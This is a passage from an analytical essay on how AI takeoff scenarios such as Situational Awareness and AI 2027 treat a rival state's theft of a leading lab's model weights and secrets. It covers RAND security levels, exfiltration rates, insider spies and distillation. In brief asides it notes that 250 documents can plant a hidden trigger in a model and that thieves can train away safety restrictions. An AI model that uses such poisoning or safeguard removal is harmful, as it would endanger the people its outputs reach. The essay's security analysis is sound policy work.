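# How AI takeoff scenarios treat the theft of a leader's model weights

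## What a stolen model gives a rival, and what it leaves out

AI takeoff scenarios are forecasts, usually written as dated stories, of a period (the takeoff) in which AI systems that do AI research rapidly make AI more capable. In several of them, a rival state, usually China, breaks into the leading American AI company and copies its most advanced model. The scenarios differ on what follows. In some, the theft erases or even reverses the American lead. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), the thief closes most of the gap and then loses ground because it has too few chips. In others, stolen models hardly matter, because access to chips and the copying of model outputs decide who leads.

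Much of the disagreement is about how much a model is worth to a rival that steals it. A follower that copies the leader's best model has the same model as the leader, but doesn't yet have the means to make the next one. How much that matters depends on how many chips the follower owns and how fast the leader is improving its models.

### The weights

A modern AI model is a large neural network. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the network performs well. The weights are saved as a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Copying the file leaves the owner's copy intact.

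*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research institute RAND, explains that a model's weights are a good target because they are the product of all the expensive inputs to the model: computing power, training data and clever methods. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training, and the computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Later models have long overtaken the ones in these estimates, but making a model still costs vastly more than running a copy of it.

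The file's main natural protection is its size. Frontier models take up terabytes, and RAND argues that this makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block.

A stolen model also starts to fall behind immediately. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives a yearly gain of about threefold from better algorithms and about fivefold growth in the computing power used to train frontier models. Together, these raise effective compute, which is raw computing power adjusted for how well the methods use it, roughly fifteenfold a year. At those rates, a thief who stole a state-of-the-art model and didn't improve it would face rivals with about four times its effective compute after six months and fifteen times after a year. The model would fall behind faster in a takeoff, because these rates are from before AI took over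 much of the research.

### Secrets, the research pipeline and chips

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, and they can be very small. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, counts it as a breach if an attacker gets one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes a company produced in the past month. A kilobyte of plain text is less than two hundred words. Dean puts the weights at two terabytes and calls the difference in size "around a million times", but those two figures differ by a factor of two billion. Dean also estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company have broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

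Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some secrets give an edge for weeks and others for years, depending on whether a better method replaces them and whether someone else finds the same trick. They also argue that a good secret can be worth more than any single model, because the thief can apply it to every later one. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that got hold of it before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model it went on to train. Using a secret this way takes chips, data and good engineers, whereas stolen weights give the thief a working capability straight away.

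Stolen weights mostly don't reveal the company's secrets, according to Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that its author describes as hastily written. A thief learns the architecture and little else, unless the company trained the model on its internal documents, in which case the thief might get secrets out just by asking the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the weights reveal somewhat more, including some of the innovations behind them. The difference may not matter much in practice, since anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the secrets already, as Banerjee also notes.

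The research pipeline, meaning the staff, code, data, training environments and experiments a company uses to make its next model, is harder to steal. A spy can copy code and data, and a rival can poach staff, but the copy goes out of date as the leader changes the original. The atomic bomb is a precedent. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a historical study, recounts how spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, which the Soviets copied for their first test. This detailed engineering knowledge transferred well, but the study doubts that research taste, an experienced scientist's sense of which problems are worth pursuing, would do the same. It also expects stolen ideas to matter less if AI progress comes mainly from building bigger models with known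 techniques.

Two things may be weakening that protection. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. Stolen blueprints for one are of limited use, because keeping it running takes decades of experience that engineers carry in their heads. But companies are now writing such know-how down for AI agents to use, and a thief can copy what they write. The other is the model itself. In *AI 2027*, the stolen model, Agent-2, has the research taste of a scientist at the 25th percentile of its maker's staff. If such a model is possible, its weights contain some of the know-how that the nuclear spies could not have carried.

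Compute is the stock of AI chips used to train models, run them and do experiments. Unlike model weights, it can't be copied, so a rival has to buy, build or smuggle each chip. Lohn says that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips despite American export controls. Chips last for years, but frontier training runs are growing fivefold a year, so a stock that could support a leading run today could support only a fifth of one a year later.

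A rival also needs chips for more than running the stolen model. In *AI 2027*, the leading company in June 2027 uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its best model as researchers, and 25% to run the experiments they order. A thief could have enough chips to run the copies but too few to test their ideas.

### Why a state would want the model

Because a theft leaves so much behind, a state might not think it worth the trouble. Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the commission in April 2026 that China's reasons to steal AI had been limited until recently. Lohn attributes this to the two countries' different goals. American companies want the most capable system at any cost, hoping it will improve itself and give them a runaway advantage. China wants its models to be widely used, so it offers free ones that are good enough for many purposes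 and cheap to develop. It also blocks American AI services and, by the time of the testimony, had bought none of the American AI chips that Washington had newly cleared for sale. Chinese officials may fear that a foreign model carries its designers' worldview or a hidden trigger. The fear of a trigger has some basis, as Lohn cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant one.

On this account, the balance has been shifting because leading models have become useful for finding flaws in software. Lohn's example was Mythos, which Anthropic was then withholding from general release, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. The AI companies also knew of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which made them tempting targets whether or not anyone wanted their models. China was already acquiring the technology by other routes, including smuggled chips and the recruitment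 of researchers. All three leading American developers had also accused Chinese firms of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one and requires no break-in.

Banerjee considers most motives for stealing a model weak. A state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the original company has more chips and lower costs. Other governments might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but probably not if free models are only a couple of months behind. Misuse is a more serious motive, since a thief can train away a model's safety restrictions and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. Banerjee sees real strategic value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. If a company's internal model makes its research five times faster, a lagging country that steals it could get the same boost.

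This fits Lohn's account better than it may seem to. A country that competes on price and reach has little use for a model slightly better than its own, but a lot of use for one that does research. So the incentive to steal should jump around when AI starts to speed up AI development, which is when the scenarios tend to place the theft.

### How hard the theft is

Most of the scenarios describe a company's defences using a scale from RAND's 2024 report. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to a class of attacker the company should be able to keep out.

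| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates; insiders | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million |
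| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Against a rival state, only SL4 and SL5 offer much protection, and the step between them is the biggest on the scale. RAND estimates that the most capable states can mount the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop more than a hundred times a year, but the kind SL5 is meant to stop only a handful of times. RAND also describes SL5 more cautiously. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but says only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to do so.

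Dean and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues both rate the protection of weights and secrets separately, because a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers but can't do the same with what its employees know. The RAND follow-up gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2. A rival stealing from such a leader would learn a good deal about how to build its model but would be unable to run it.

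### Measuring the lead

Estimating how much of a lead survives a theft requires a measure of research speed. *AI 2027* uses the research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. In early 2026 of the scenario, the fictional American leader OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5, so it makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without. The multiplier includes the time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so it measures more than coding speed.

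The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, however. In the scenario, about half of ordinary AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute, which keeps growing at its usual pace. So when OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10, its overall progress speeds up only about fivefold. The multiplier is also relative to the pace of ordinary research. If ordinary research would hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, research with a multiplier of 100 would hit the same limit in 18 to 37 days.

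The main thing a rival gains by stealing a model is faster research. AI 2027 estimates that China could raise its research speed by nearly 50% by stealing OpenBrain's early model, Agent-1.

There are two ways to state how far behind a follower is, and they can move in opposite directions. The lag is measured on the calendar: how many months ago was the leader where the follower is now? The capability gap is the amount of research progress between them, counted in months of work at ordinary human pace. Roughly,

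capability gap = lag × the leader's average multiplier over that lag.

In the scenario, DeepCent, the fictional Chinese leader, cuts its lag behind OpenBrain by two thirds between mid-2026 and August 2027, but the gap measured in months of work at least doubles. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, much the same as the half-year that Lohn gave for real Chinese models that spring. OpenBrain's multiplier is then about 1.5, so the gap is about nine months of work. By August 2027, after the theft, DeepCent is only two months behind, but OpenBrain's multiplier has climbed from 10 to 25 over those two months, so the gap is between 20 and 50 months of work.

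Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made this point before any of these scenarios. It compared two AI projects to cyclists climbing a hill, with the gap between them widening once the leader goes over the top. In Bostrom's numerical example, a takeoff needs nine months to reach the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start would then finish three months before its rival reached the nine-month point. For six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, Bostrom put the gap between the leading country and the next at between one and 60 months, and noted that the laggards had often profited from spying. He expected powerful states to try to acquire foreign AI projects by theft or bribery, among other means. The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a lead in AI would be decisive.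 In a guest passage in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, he argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

Bostrom had claimed that a rival might need many months to switch to the leader's approach even if it could watch the leader closely. Larks, a commenter in the same reading group, asked why a rival with access to the code couldn't simply run it, a question that every later theft scenario has to answer. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, later suggested two reasons for delay. The rival may be slow to accept that its own approach is losing, and the code may be specific to the leader's hardware. A stolen model solves much of the first problem, since the thief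 can try it out and see how good it is, but the hardware problem remains. In *AI 2027*, China's chips are a mixture of smuggled, older and domestic ones that are harder to work with, and after the theft DeepCent has to scramble to get Agent-2 running efficiently.

Adaptation time is how long a thief needs to get a stolen model running well and contributing to the thief's own research. The faster the leader is moving, the further the thief falls behind during this time. Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's pace, so if a thief took two months to adapt it, OpenBrain would do six months' worth of work in the meantime. The thief, still using its older tools, might do two or three. It would therefore be three or four months of research behind when it started using the stolen model, even before its shortage of chips made any difference.

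## Situational Awareness: theft on the eve of automated research erases the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on keeping superhuman AI under control, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. OpenAI had dismissed him that spring, by his own account after he sent its board a memo on security (Dubach, 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). In the essay's chapter on security, he argues that a rival far behind could catch up by stealing one file at the right moment.

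The argument depends on what the stolen model can do. When Aschenbrenner wrote, the obvious target was GPT-4, and he thought China would gain little from its weights without the recipe behind them.

That changes once a model can do AI research by itself, which Aschenbrenner thought plausible by 2027. In his chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he expected tens of millions of AI chips to exist by then, enough to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. A leading AI company in 2024 had a few hundred researchers. With so many automated researchers, the model's owner might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Aschenbrenner calls this an intelligence explosion, and it corresponds to the takeoff in other scenarios.

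If China stole the automated researcher just before the US put it to work, it could run its own copies, automate its own research and start its own takeoff. "Any lead the US had would vanish," Aschenbrenner writes. It wouldn't matter much how far behind China had been, because it would now have the same model. In a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that China might reach superintelligence first if it took fewer precautions. *AI 2027* is less pessimistic about the same kind of theft, and the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* attributes this to the US advantage in compute.

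### Why secrets come before weights

Aschenbrenner argues that even if the automated researcher is the main prize, a company can't safely wait until it has one to tighten security, because the methods for building it can leak years before the model exists. He thought companies would soon run out of good text to train on. In 2024 they were working on ways around this, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and training on data that other models generate. He expected every later model to use whatever worked.

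Aschenbrenner wanted companies to give their algorithmic secrets the highest protection years before their weights needed it. But he thought they couldn't put off work on securing the weights, because protecting those against a state would take new hardware and very different data centres. A company that waited until it had an automated researcher would be years too late. It would then have to either press on, and probably let China steal the model, or stop until its security caught up.

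He estimates that the secrets American companies could keep might be worth 10 to 100 times more compute. The reasoning is that better algorithms make compute go further, by about half an order of magnitude more each year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half of one is the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If one country's algorithms are *t* years ahead, its advantage is roughly

compute advantage = 10^(t/2).

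A two-year lead in methods is worth a factor of 10 in compute, and a four-year lead a factor of 100. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead by default, because they had stopped publishing their best methods. He estimated that American export controls perhaps tripled what Chinese companies pay for compute. On these numbers, a leak of one year's worth of methods would cancel that increase.

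Aschenbrenner argues that China could use what it stole, despite the objection that it would lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers learn on the job and can't easily write down. Running a huge training job does take practice, he says, but Chinese companies had already shown they could do it. Someone could explain the recipe, such as the model's architecture and how to balance its size against its data, in an hour's phone call. On this view, a spy doesn't need to pass on research taste, which nuclear spies couldn't do, because the recipe already contains what good taste found.

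### Ninety per cent speed

The same brevity makes the secrets hard to guard. Aschenbrenner says that thousands of people at the American companies had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that a Chinese company could offer any of these people $100 million to join it. He still thinks the companies could protect their secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. He points to Wall Street trading firms, which manage to keep their edge even though an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy it.

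Defending against a state that has made AI its top priority is much harder. Aschenbrenner's list of measures includes data centres with no outside connection, constant monitoring of staff, and research only in rooms built for classified work. Companies would have to protect the chips that run models as well as the ones that train them, since the automated researchers would run on both. He cites a security expert who thought only something close to a government project could bring China's chance of stealing the weights below 10%.

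Tighter security would slow research, and some people think it isn't worth the delay. Aschenbrenner answers that they are considering the interests of a single company. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown may lose to its American competitors, so none of them wants to go first. He argues that the country is better off going at 90% speed and keeping the results than going at full speed and having China steal everything. He also expects the government to force a security crackdown eventually, and thinks it will disrupt research less if companies have prepared for it.

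The argument depends on the theft being fast. Suppose that Chinese companies start level and, working alone, progress at 60% of the speed that American companies could reach without tight security. If tight security slows the Americans to 90% of that speed, they gain 0.3 years' worth of work on the Chinese each year. Without it, they gain nothing if their secrets leak instantly, as Aschenbrenner assumes. But if the secrets take six months to reach China and be put to use, the Americans keep a steady six-month lead without tight security, and would need 20 months to match that lead with it. Tight security would still produce a much larger lead over several years, but it might not over a short takeoff.

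It also depends on the slowdown being small. In the same example, security that slowed the leader by 40% would leave it no faster than its rival. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that state-proof security would slow down research "a lot", including safety research. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the lead partly to allow time for safety research.

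### A lead of months or a lead of years

Aschenbrenner doubts that the United States would stay ahead by being faster in other ways if its secrets and weights leaked. China might outbuild it, since he expected electric power to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. China could also make chips comparable to Nvidia's A100, an older design, at two or three times the cost for the same performance. And it might be less cautious, so a theft that only made the two countries' models equal could be enough for China to win.

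He also replies that the size of the lead matters even if the United States keeps it. With a lead of one to two years, the leader could stop for six months in the middle of the takeoff to check that its AI was safe, and still be ahead. It could also build defences against any new weapons that AI had made possible. With a lead of one to two months it would have time for neither, and both countries would rush through the most dangerous period.

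Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of a few months might be militarily decisive. The two claims are consistent if research has sped up. At ten times the ordinary pace, a two-month lead equals 20 months of ordinary work, which could be the difference between AI at about human level and AI well above it. But officials would still have only two months to understand what is happening and decide what to do.

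However, a long lead helps with safety only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down and keeps its weights secure while it does. If the weights aren't secure, a rival could steal the model during the six-month pause and continue developing it, which would make the pause worse than useless.

### What the thief needs chips for

Aschenbrenner writes that the stolen model would be all China needed to automate AI research and build superintelligence. But his own account of the takeoff suggests that China would also need a great many chips.

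Copying the weights takes almost no compute. Running the model takes more, but a thief could manage with fewer chips at first. On Aschenbrenner's figures, a tenth of the leader's chips could still run the equivalent of ten million researchers, far more than any company has ever employed. Testing those researchers' ideas would be harder. Aschenbrenner calls compute for experiments the most important bottleneck in a takeoff, and it is why he expects a million times more research effort to speed up progress only about tenfold. A thief would face the same bottleneck with fewer chips, and would then need still more chips to train the next model.

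He replies that researchers can test many ideas on small models, and that the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took only eight chips and a few days to train. He also argues that automated researchers would waste less compute, because they'd make fewer mistakes and have better intuitions about which experiments were worth running.

Later research makes the first of these replies less convincing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with various improvements removed and measured how much extra compute each needed to perform as well as before. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The switch to the Transformer reduced it by much more, and the reduction grew with scale, from about eightfold for weak models to 29-fold for somewhat better ones and, by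 extrapolation, about 350-fold at 2023 levels of training compute. They conclude that companies with more compute gain more from the same algorithms, and that breakthroughs can be hard to recognise in small experiments.

If that's right, secrets would be worth the full "10 to 100 times more compute" only to a thief who already had a large stock of chips, so they don't substitute for chips in the way that figure implies. The evidence is limited, though. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of what a leading model has, and the study leaves out reinforcement learning, the sort of secret Aschenbrenner was most worried about.

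*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the point with an extreme case, in which better algorithms stop helping once they outrun the compute available for training. Capability then levels off in proportion to the square of that compute, so a country with a tenth of the chips would reach only a hundredth of the capability. But the paper also suggests that companies may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up. Automated researchers in a country short of chips could look for methods that suit small scale, though nobody knows how many exist.

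Running costs are also a problem for the thief. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what happens if models improve mainly by thinking for longer about each task. If each task takes a hundred times more compute, the same hardware can run only a hundredth as many tasks at once. A thief would avoid the cost of training, but running the model at any serious scale would cost far more. Stolen weights would then be worth less than Aschenbrenner supposed. Ord's conclusion is weaker if a company uses the long thinking to train a better model, because some of the benefit then ends up in the weights.

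So Aschenbrenner's claim that theft would erase the lead depends on his claim about what China can build, because China would also need enough chips to use the stolen automated researcher about as well as its makers could. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has about ten times as much compute as China, an advantage worth one to two years. With a gap that large, the theft would shorten the lead a lot but probably wouldn't erase it.

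### Did the breakthroughs leak?

Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, by June 2026 at the latest. The first breakthrough he named, reinforcement learning, reached China sooner. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in autumn 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025.

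DeepSeek seems to have built R1 without espionage. It published its method in a paper, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that the company rewarded the model for reaching correct answers and let it find its own way of reasoning. DeepSeek told the paper's reviewers that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall, couldn't rule out copying, but thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work showed that the method was probably good enough without it.

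The NSA, CISA and FBI gave a different account of R1 in a joint advisory of September 2026. They accused DeepSeek of organised campaigns to extract reasoning and other abilities from American models, and of using the results to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. They described distillation as the core of Chinese companies' AI development. The House Homeland Security Committee likewise found, in a joint report (2026), that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models. Both accounts of R1 could be partly true, since a company can discover a method that works and also copy a competitor's answers. Either way, guarding the secrets would not have been enough, because DeepSeek could have found the method itself, and distillation uses the service that a company sells to its customers.

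Some thefts may have gone undetected. Aschenbrenner's example is a Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with copying the company's AI code. He had pasted it into a notes app, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. In Aschenbrenner's view, Google caught him only because he then drew attention to himself, for example by starting a company in China. A more careful thief might have got away with it, so the lack of a known theft of model weights is weak evidence that none has happened.

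Assessments of the forecast have been mixed. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026), an evaluation done largely by the AI model Claude, found security about as inadequate as Aschenbrenner had said, but faulted him for not expecting China to innovate independently. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), also written with much help from AI, was harsher. Aschenbrenner had expected secret methods to give American companies a durable advantage over open models, which anyone can download. The scorecard marked this prediction wrong because the best Chinese models were only three to six months behind by June 2026. At half an order of magnitude a year, an algorithmic lead of that length amounts to a factor of between 1.3 and 1.8, far less than 10 to 100. One commenter objected that the open models were still far enough behind for an arms race to make sense. The comparison also leaves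 out models that the American companies hadn't released.

Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner's nuclear analogy fails here, because governments could keep the bomb from spreading by controlling the uranium or plutonium it needs, whereas algorithms spread through papers and reverse engineering. Aschenbrenner does have a case in which a secret alone made the difference. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements of graphite, a material that can help sustain a chain reaction. The Germans measured it themselves, got the wrong answer and chose heavy water instead, which set their programme back badly. But that secret mattered so much because the Germans made a mistake, while DeepSeek, if its account is right, found what it needed without help.

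The scorecard concludes that locking down the laboratories buys time but doesn't deny China the technology. Even a short delay may matter, because if research were going ten times faster than normal, three to six months would put China 30 to 60 months of ordinary work behind. But a rival that also had an automated researcher could rediscover the leader's methods much sooner. So once a takeoff starts, protecting the secrets may not do much good unless the weights are safe too.

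China might not go to such lengths. In the comments on Harris's evaluation, a reader called huw argued that there was no arms race, because China had no frontier laboratories, hadn't produced a capable chip and hadn't mounted a state cyberattack to steal weights or secrets. The reader added that distilling models was easier. Another commenter thought Chinese companies were more competitive than that, but pointed out that Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia chips, which a country racing to AGI wouldn't do. Lohn's testimony about China's priorities also supports this doubt.

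Even so, American officials have become more worried. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, witnesses said that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, though others warned against broad measures aimed at China (Magnier 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). A month later, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies hadn't kept pace with the theft (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In 2024 Aschenbrenner called it a saving grace that China's leaders probably didn't yet take AGI seriously, and he expected them to start once AI was visibly automating software engineering. He never claimed that China was already making an all-out effort.

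## AI 2027: when China steals the model, and why only once

China makes an all-out effort in *AI 2027*, which came out in April 2025. In the scenario, its government starts to merge the country's AI companies into a single project under DeepCent in mid-2026, and its intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. Aschenbrenner had described what might follow if China stole the right model at the right moment. In *AI 2027*, the agencies expect to get perhaps one chance, so China's leaders first have to work out when that moment is.

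### Steal now or wait

In AI 2027, China's spies already pass on algorithmic secrets all the time. The weights are much harder to steal because they are a file of several terabytes on a closely guarded server. By mid-2026 OpenBrain has reached level 3 on RAND's security scale, which is enough to stop criminal gangs but not a leading state. China's intelligence agencies think they can copy the file with help from their spies inside the company, but they expect OpenBrain to notice and tighten its security, which might rule out another attempt. So China's leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1, OpenBrain's best model at the time, and waiting for a better one, when OpenBrain's defences may be too strong for them to steal anything.

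A rough calculation shows when a thief gains more by waiting for a better model. OpenBrain's research progress multiplier is 1.5 with Agent-1 and 3 with Agent-2, which arrives in January 2027. Suppose the thief has no useful AI of its own and benefits from a stolen model as much as OpenBrain does. If it steals Agent-1 at the end of June 2026, it gains half a month of extra research every month, or seven months' worth by the end of August 2027. If it steals Agent-2 at the end of February 2027, it gains two extra months of research every month, or 12 months' worth by the same date. Waiting is then better if the later theft is more than 7/12 (about 58%) as likely to succeed as the earlier one. If the thief counts gains through the end of December 2027 instead, that threshold falls to 45%.

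This ignores that stealing Agent-1 early could help DeepCent build better models sooner. It also treats the odds as known. A thief may have a fair idea of how good the company's security is today, but has to guess how fast it will improve. In the story, security improves slowly. OpenBrain is still at level 3 in February 2027, so China loses little by waiting.

Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails, because it has waited too long and put too little effort into infiltrating the right places. So a state can delay the theft itself, but it has to recruit insiders years ahead, before anyone knows which model they will help to steal.

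### The theft of Agent-2

OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, so the public and rival American companies don't know everything the model can do. The only people who do are the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years.

In February 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the American government. Officials are most interested in its hacking ability. It is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. Someone suggests nationalising the company. The President, on the advice of technology executives, settles for adding security requirements to OpenBrain's military contract.

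These come too late. China's leaders have also seen how important Agent-2 is, and they order its theft. With an insider's help, their agents copy the model's weights in under two hours. An AI agent monitoring OpenBrain's network notices an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House, but the theft still succeeds.

The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and their first job is to prevent another theft of weights. The President also authorises retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI compute to a single site with no outside connections. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. In May, the government starts requiring security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and many of the spies lose their access. One keeps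 sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing until August, when the Americans wiretap OpenBrain's employees and catch the spy.

China steals Agent-2 at a good but not perfect time. Only a month later, OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which is better than the best human engineers at all the coding that AI research involves. Agent-2 is less capable than the automated researcher Aschenbrenner had in mind, because it still needs human researchers to manage it. OpenBrain also trains Agent-2 almost continuously and updates its weights every day, so the stolen copy is out of date by the next day.

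In the project's tabletop exercise, China steals a more capable model than it does in the written scenario. According to the AI 2027 website, the exercise has run more than 30 times and begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen its weights. In the written scenario, the first superhuman coder is Agent-3, which China never gets. The scenario's date for the theft is therefore one plausible choice among several, and a delay of a month or two would have given China a much better model.

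### The security forecast

Dean's supplement to the scenario estimates how well OpenBrain could defend itself at each date. It splits RAND's scale into one for weights and one for secrets. A company is at a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its best model in under two months. For secrets, it needs the same chance of keeping the attacker from getting more than a kilobyte of important material. The forecast for OpenBrain follows.

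| Date | Size of best model | Weights level | Secrets level | Staff with broad access to secrets | Of these, leaking to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 4 TB | 2 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 8 TB | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 10 TB | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 8 TB | 4 | 3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 TB | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

The theft happens between the second and third rows, when security for the weights is at level 3. Dean thinks even this level is hard for a young company to reach, because it requires defending against insiders, and about 1,000 people at a leading company routinely handle the weights. Companies also have little reason to restrict access while open models are close behind. The theft gives them a stronger reason, and the government helps, but Dean still expects moving from level 3 to level 5 to take about 12 months. OpenBrain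 reaches level 5 in December 2027, the same month it builds superintelligence in the version of the story that the forecast follows.

By April 2027, DeepCent's weights, including its stolen copy of Agent-2, are protected at security level 4, while OpenBrain's are still at level 3. China is ahead on security because it has gathered its researchers and chips in one place and fears American sabotage.

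In this forecast, the best model in April 2027 takes up ten terabytes, so a thief who wants it within two months has to copy five terabytes a month. That is a steady 1.9 megabytes a second, less than many home internet connections can carry. To stop a patient thief, a company has to restrict its data centres' outside connections so tightly that even this flow would stand out. But a one-kilobyte secret is five billion times smaller than a month's share of the weights, so no bandwidth limit would stop it from leaking.

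Some of the earlier figures don't follow the two-month rule. Dean gives a required rate of one terabyte a month for the four-terabyte model of December 2025, and 2.5 terabytes a month for the eight-terabyte model of December 2026. At those rates, copying would take four months for the first model and just over three for the second. Both rates therefore understate how fast a thief would have to work.

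Dean also expects the file to shrink from ten terabytes to five between April and December 2027, because better algorithms get more out of a smaller model. The smaller file is easier to copy out just as OpenBrain's models become most worth stealing, so the company's other defences have to compensate.

The risk of secrets leaking depends more on how many people know them than on the size of the file. Dean assumes that about 1% of OpenBrain's staff with broad access are leaking to China in 2026, up from 0.5% two years earlier, which is roughly the rate of spying in the Manhattan Project. OpenBrain can't find all the spies, so it cuts the number of people who know the secrets from 2,000 to 100, none of whom is a spy by December 2027.

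That may be too hopeful. In one of the polls Dean used, security specialists gave a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government had picked the group to avoid this. They gave 32% for a Chinese project. If every researcher is equally likely to be compromised, 51% implies a chance of about one in 280 for each, and a group of 100 would still have a 30% chance of including one. Dean is also more cautious in the text than in the table, and doesn't expect secrets to reach level 5 until 2028.

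### What the security specialists expected

The other polls come from the same two workshops and are small. In November 2024, 27 people answered questions at a workshop on AI security in Berkeley. Of these, 78% agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030, and only two people disagreed. A smaller majority, 63%, thought that no company would reach level 5 for its weights unless the law pushed it to and the government helped. And 56% said the government could not bring a whole frontier project to level 5 in under six months, even if it made this its top defence priority, with a budget of more than $100 billion.

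The second poll, in January 2025, had ten participants. They gave a 47% chance that the American government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. They gave a 33% chance that, if the government learned that China had stolen a strong hacking model, it would step in urgently and bring security to level 5 within six months. They gave about a 42% chance that Stargate, OpenAI's giant data centre project, or a cluster of similar size would meet level 5 before 2028.

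Dean adjusts some of these numbers in the defender's favour because AI moves unusually fast in the scenario and the government pays more attention to it. In the forecast, the government finds out within four weeks and OpenBrain reaches level 5 by the end of 2027, although the participants thought each of these slightly less likely than not. The adjustments are reasonable for a single story, but the idea that China gets only one chance depends heavily on the government finding out that quickly. If nobody notices the theft, OpenBrain has no new reason to tighten its security, and China can come back for the next model. The participants estimated a 53% chance that a theft in February would still be secret a month later, when OpenBrain builds Agent-3.

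Ten people's guesses are weak evidence either way. The participants had also chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, so they may worry about theft more than most people do. If they are too pessimistic about theft, they may also be too pessimistic about detection. In that case, fewer thefts would succeed than they guessed, and any that did would be more likely to be the last.

### Would China steal only once?

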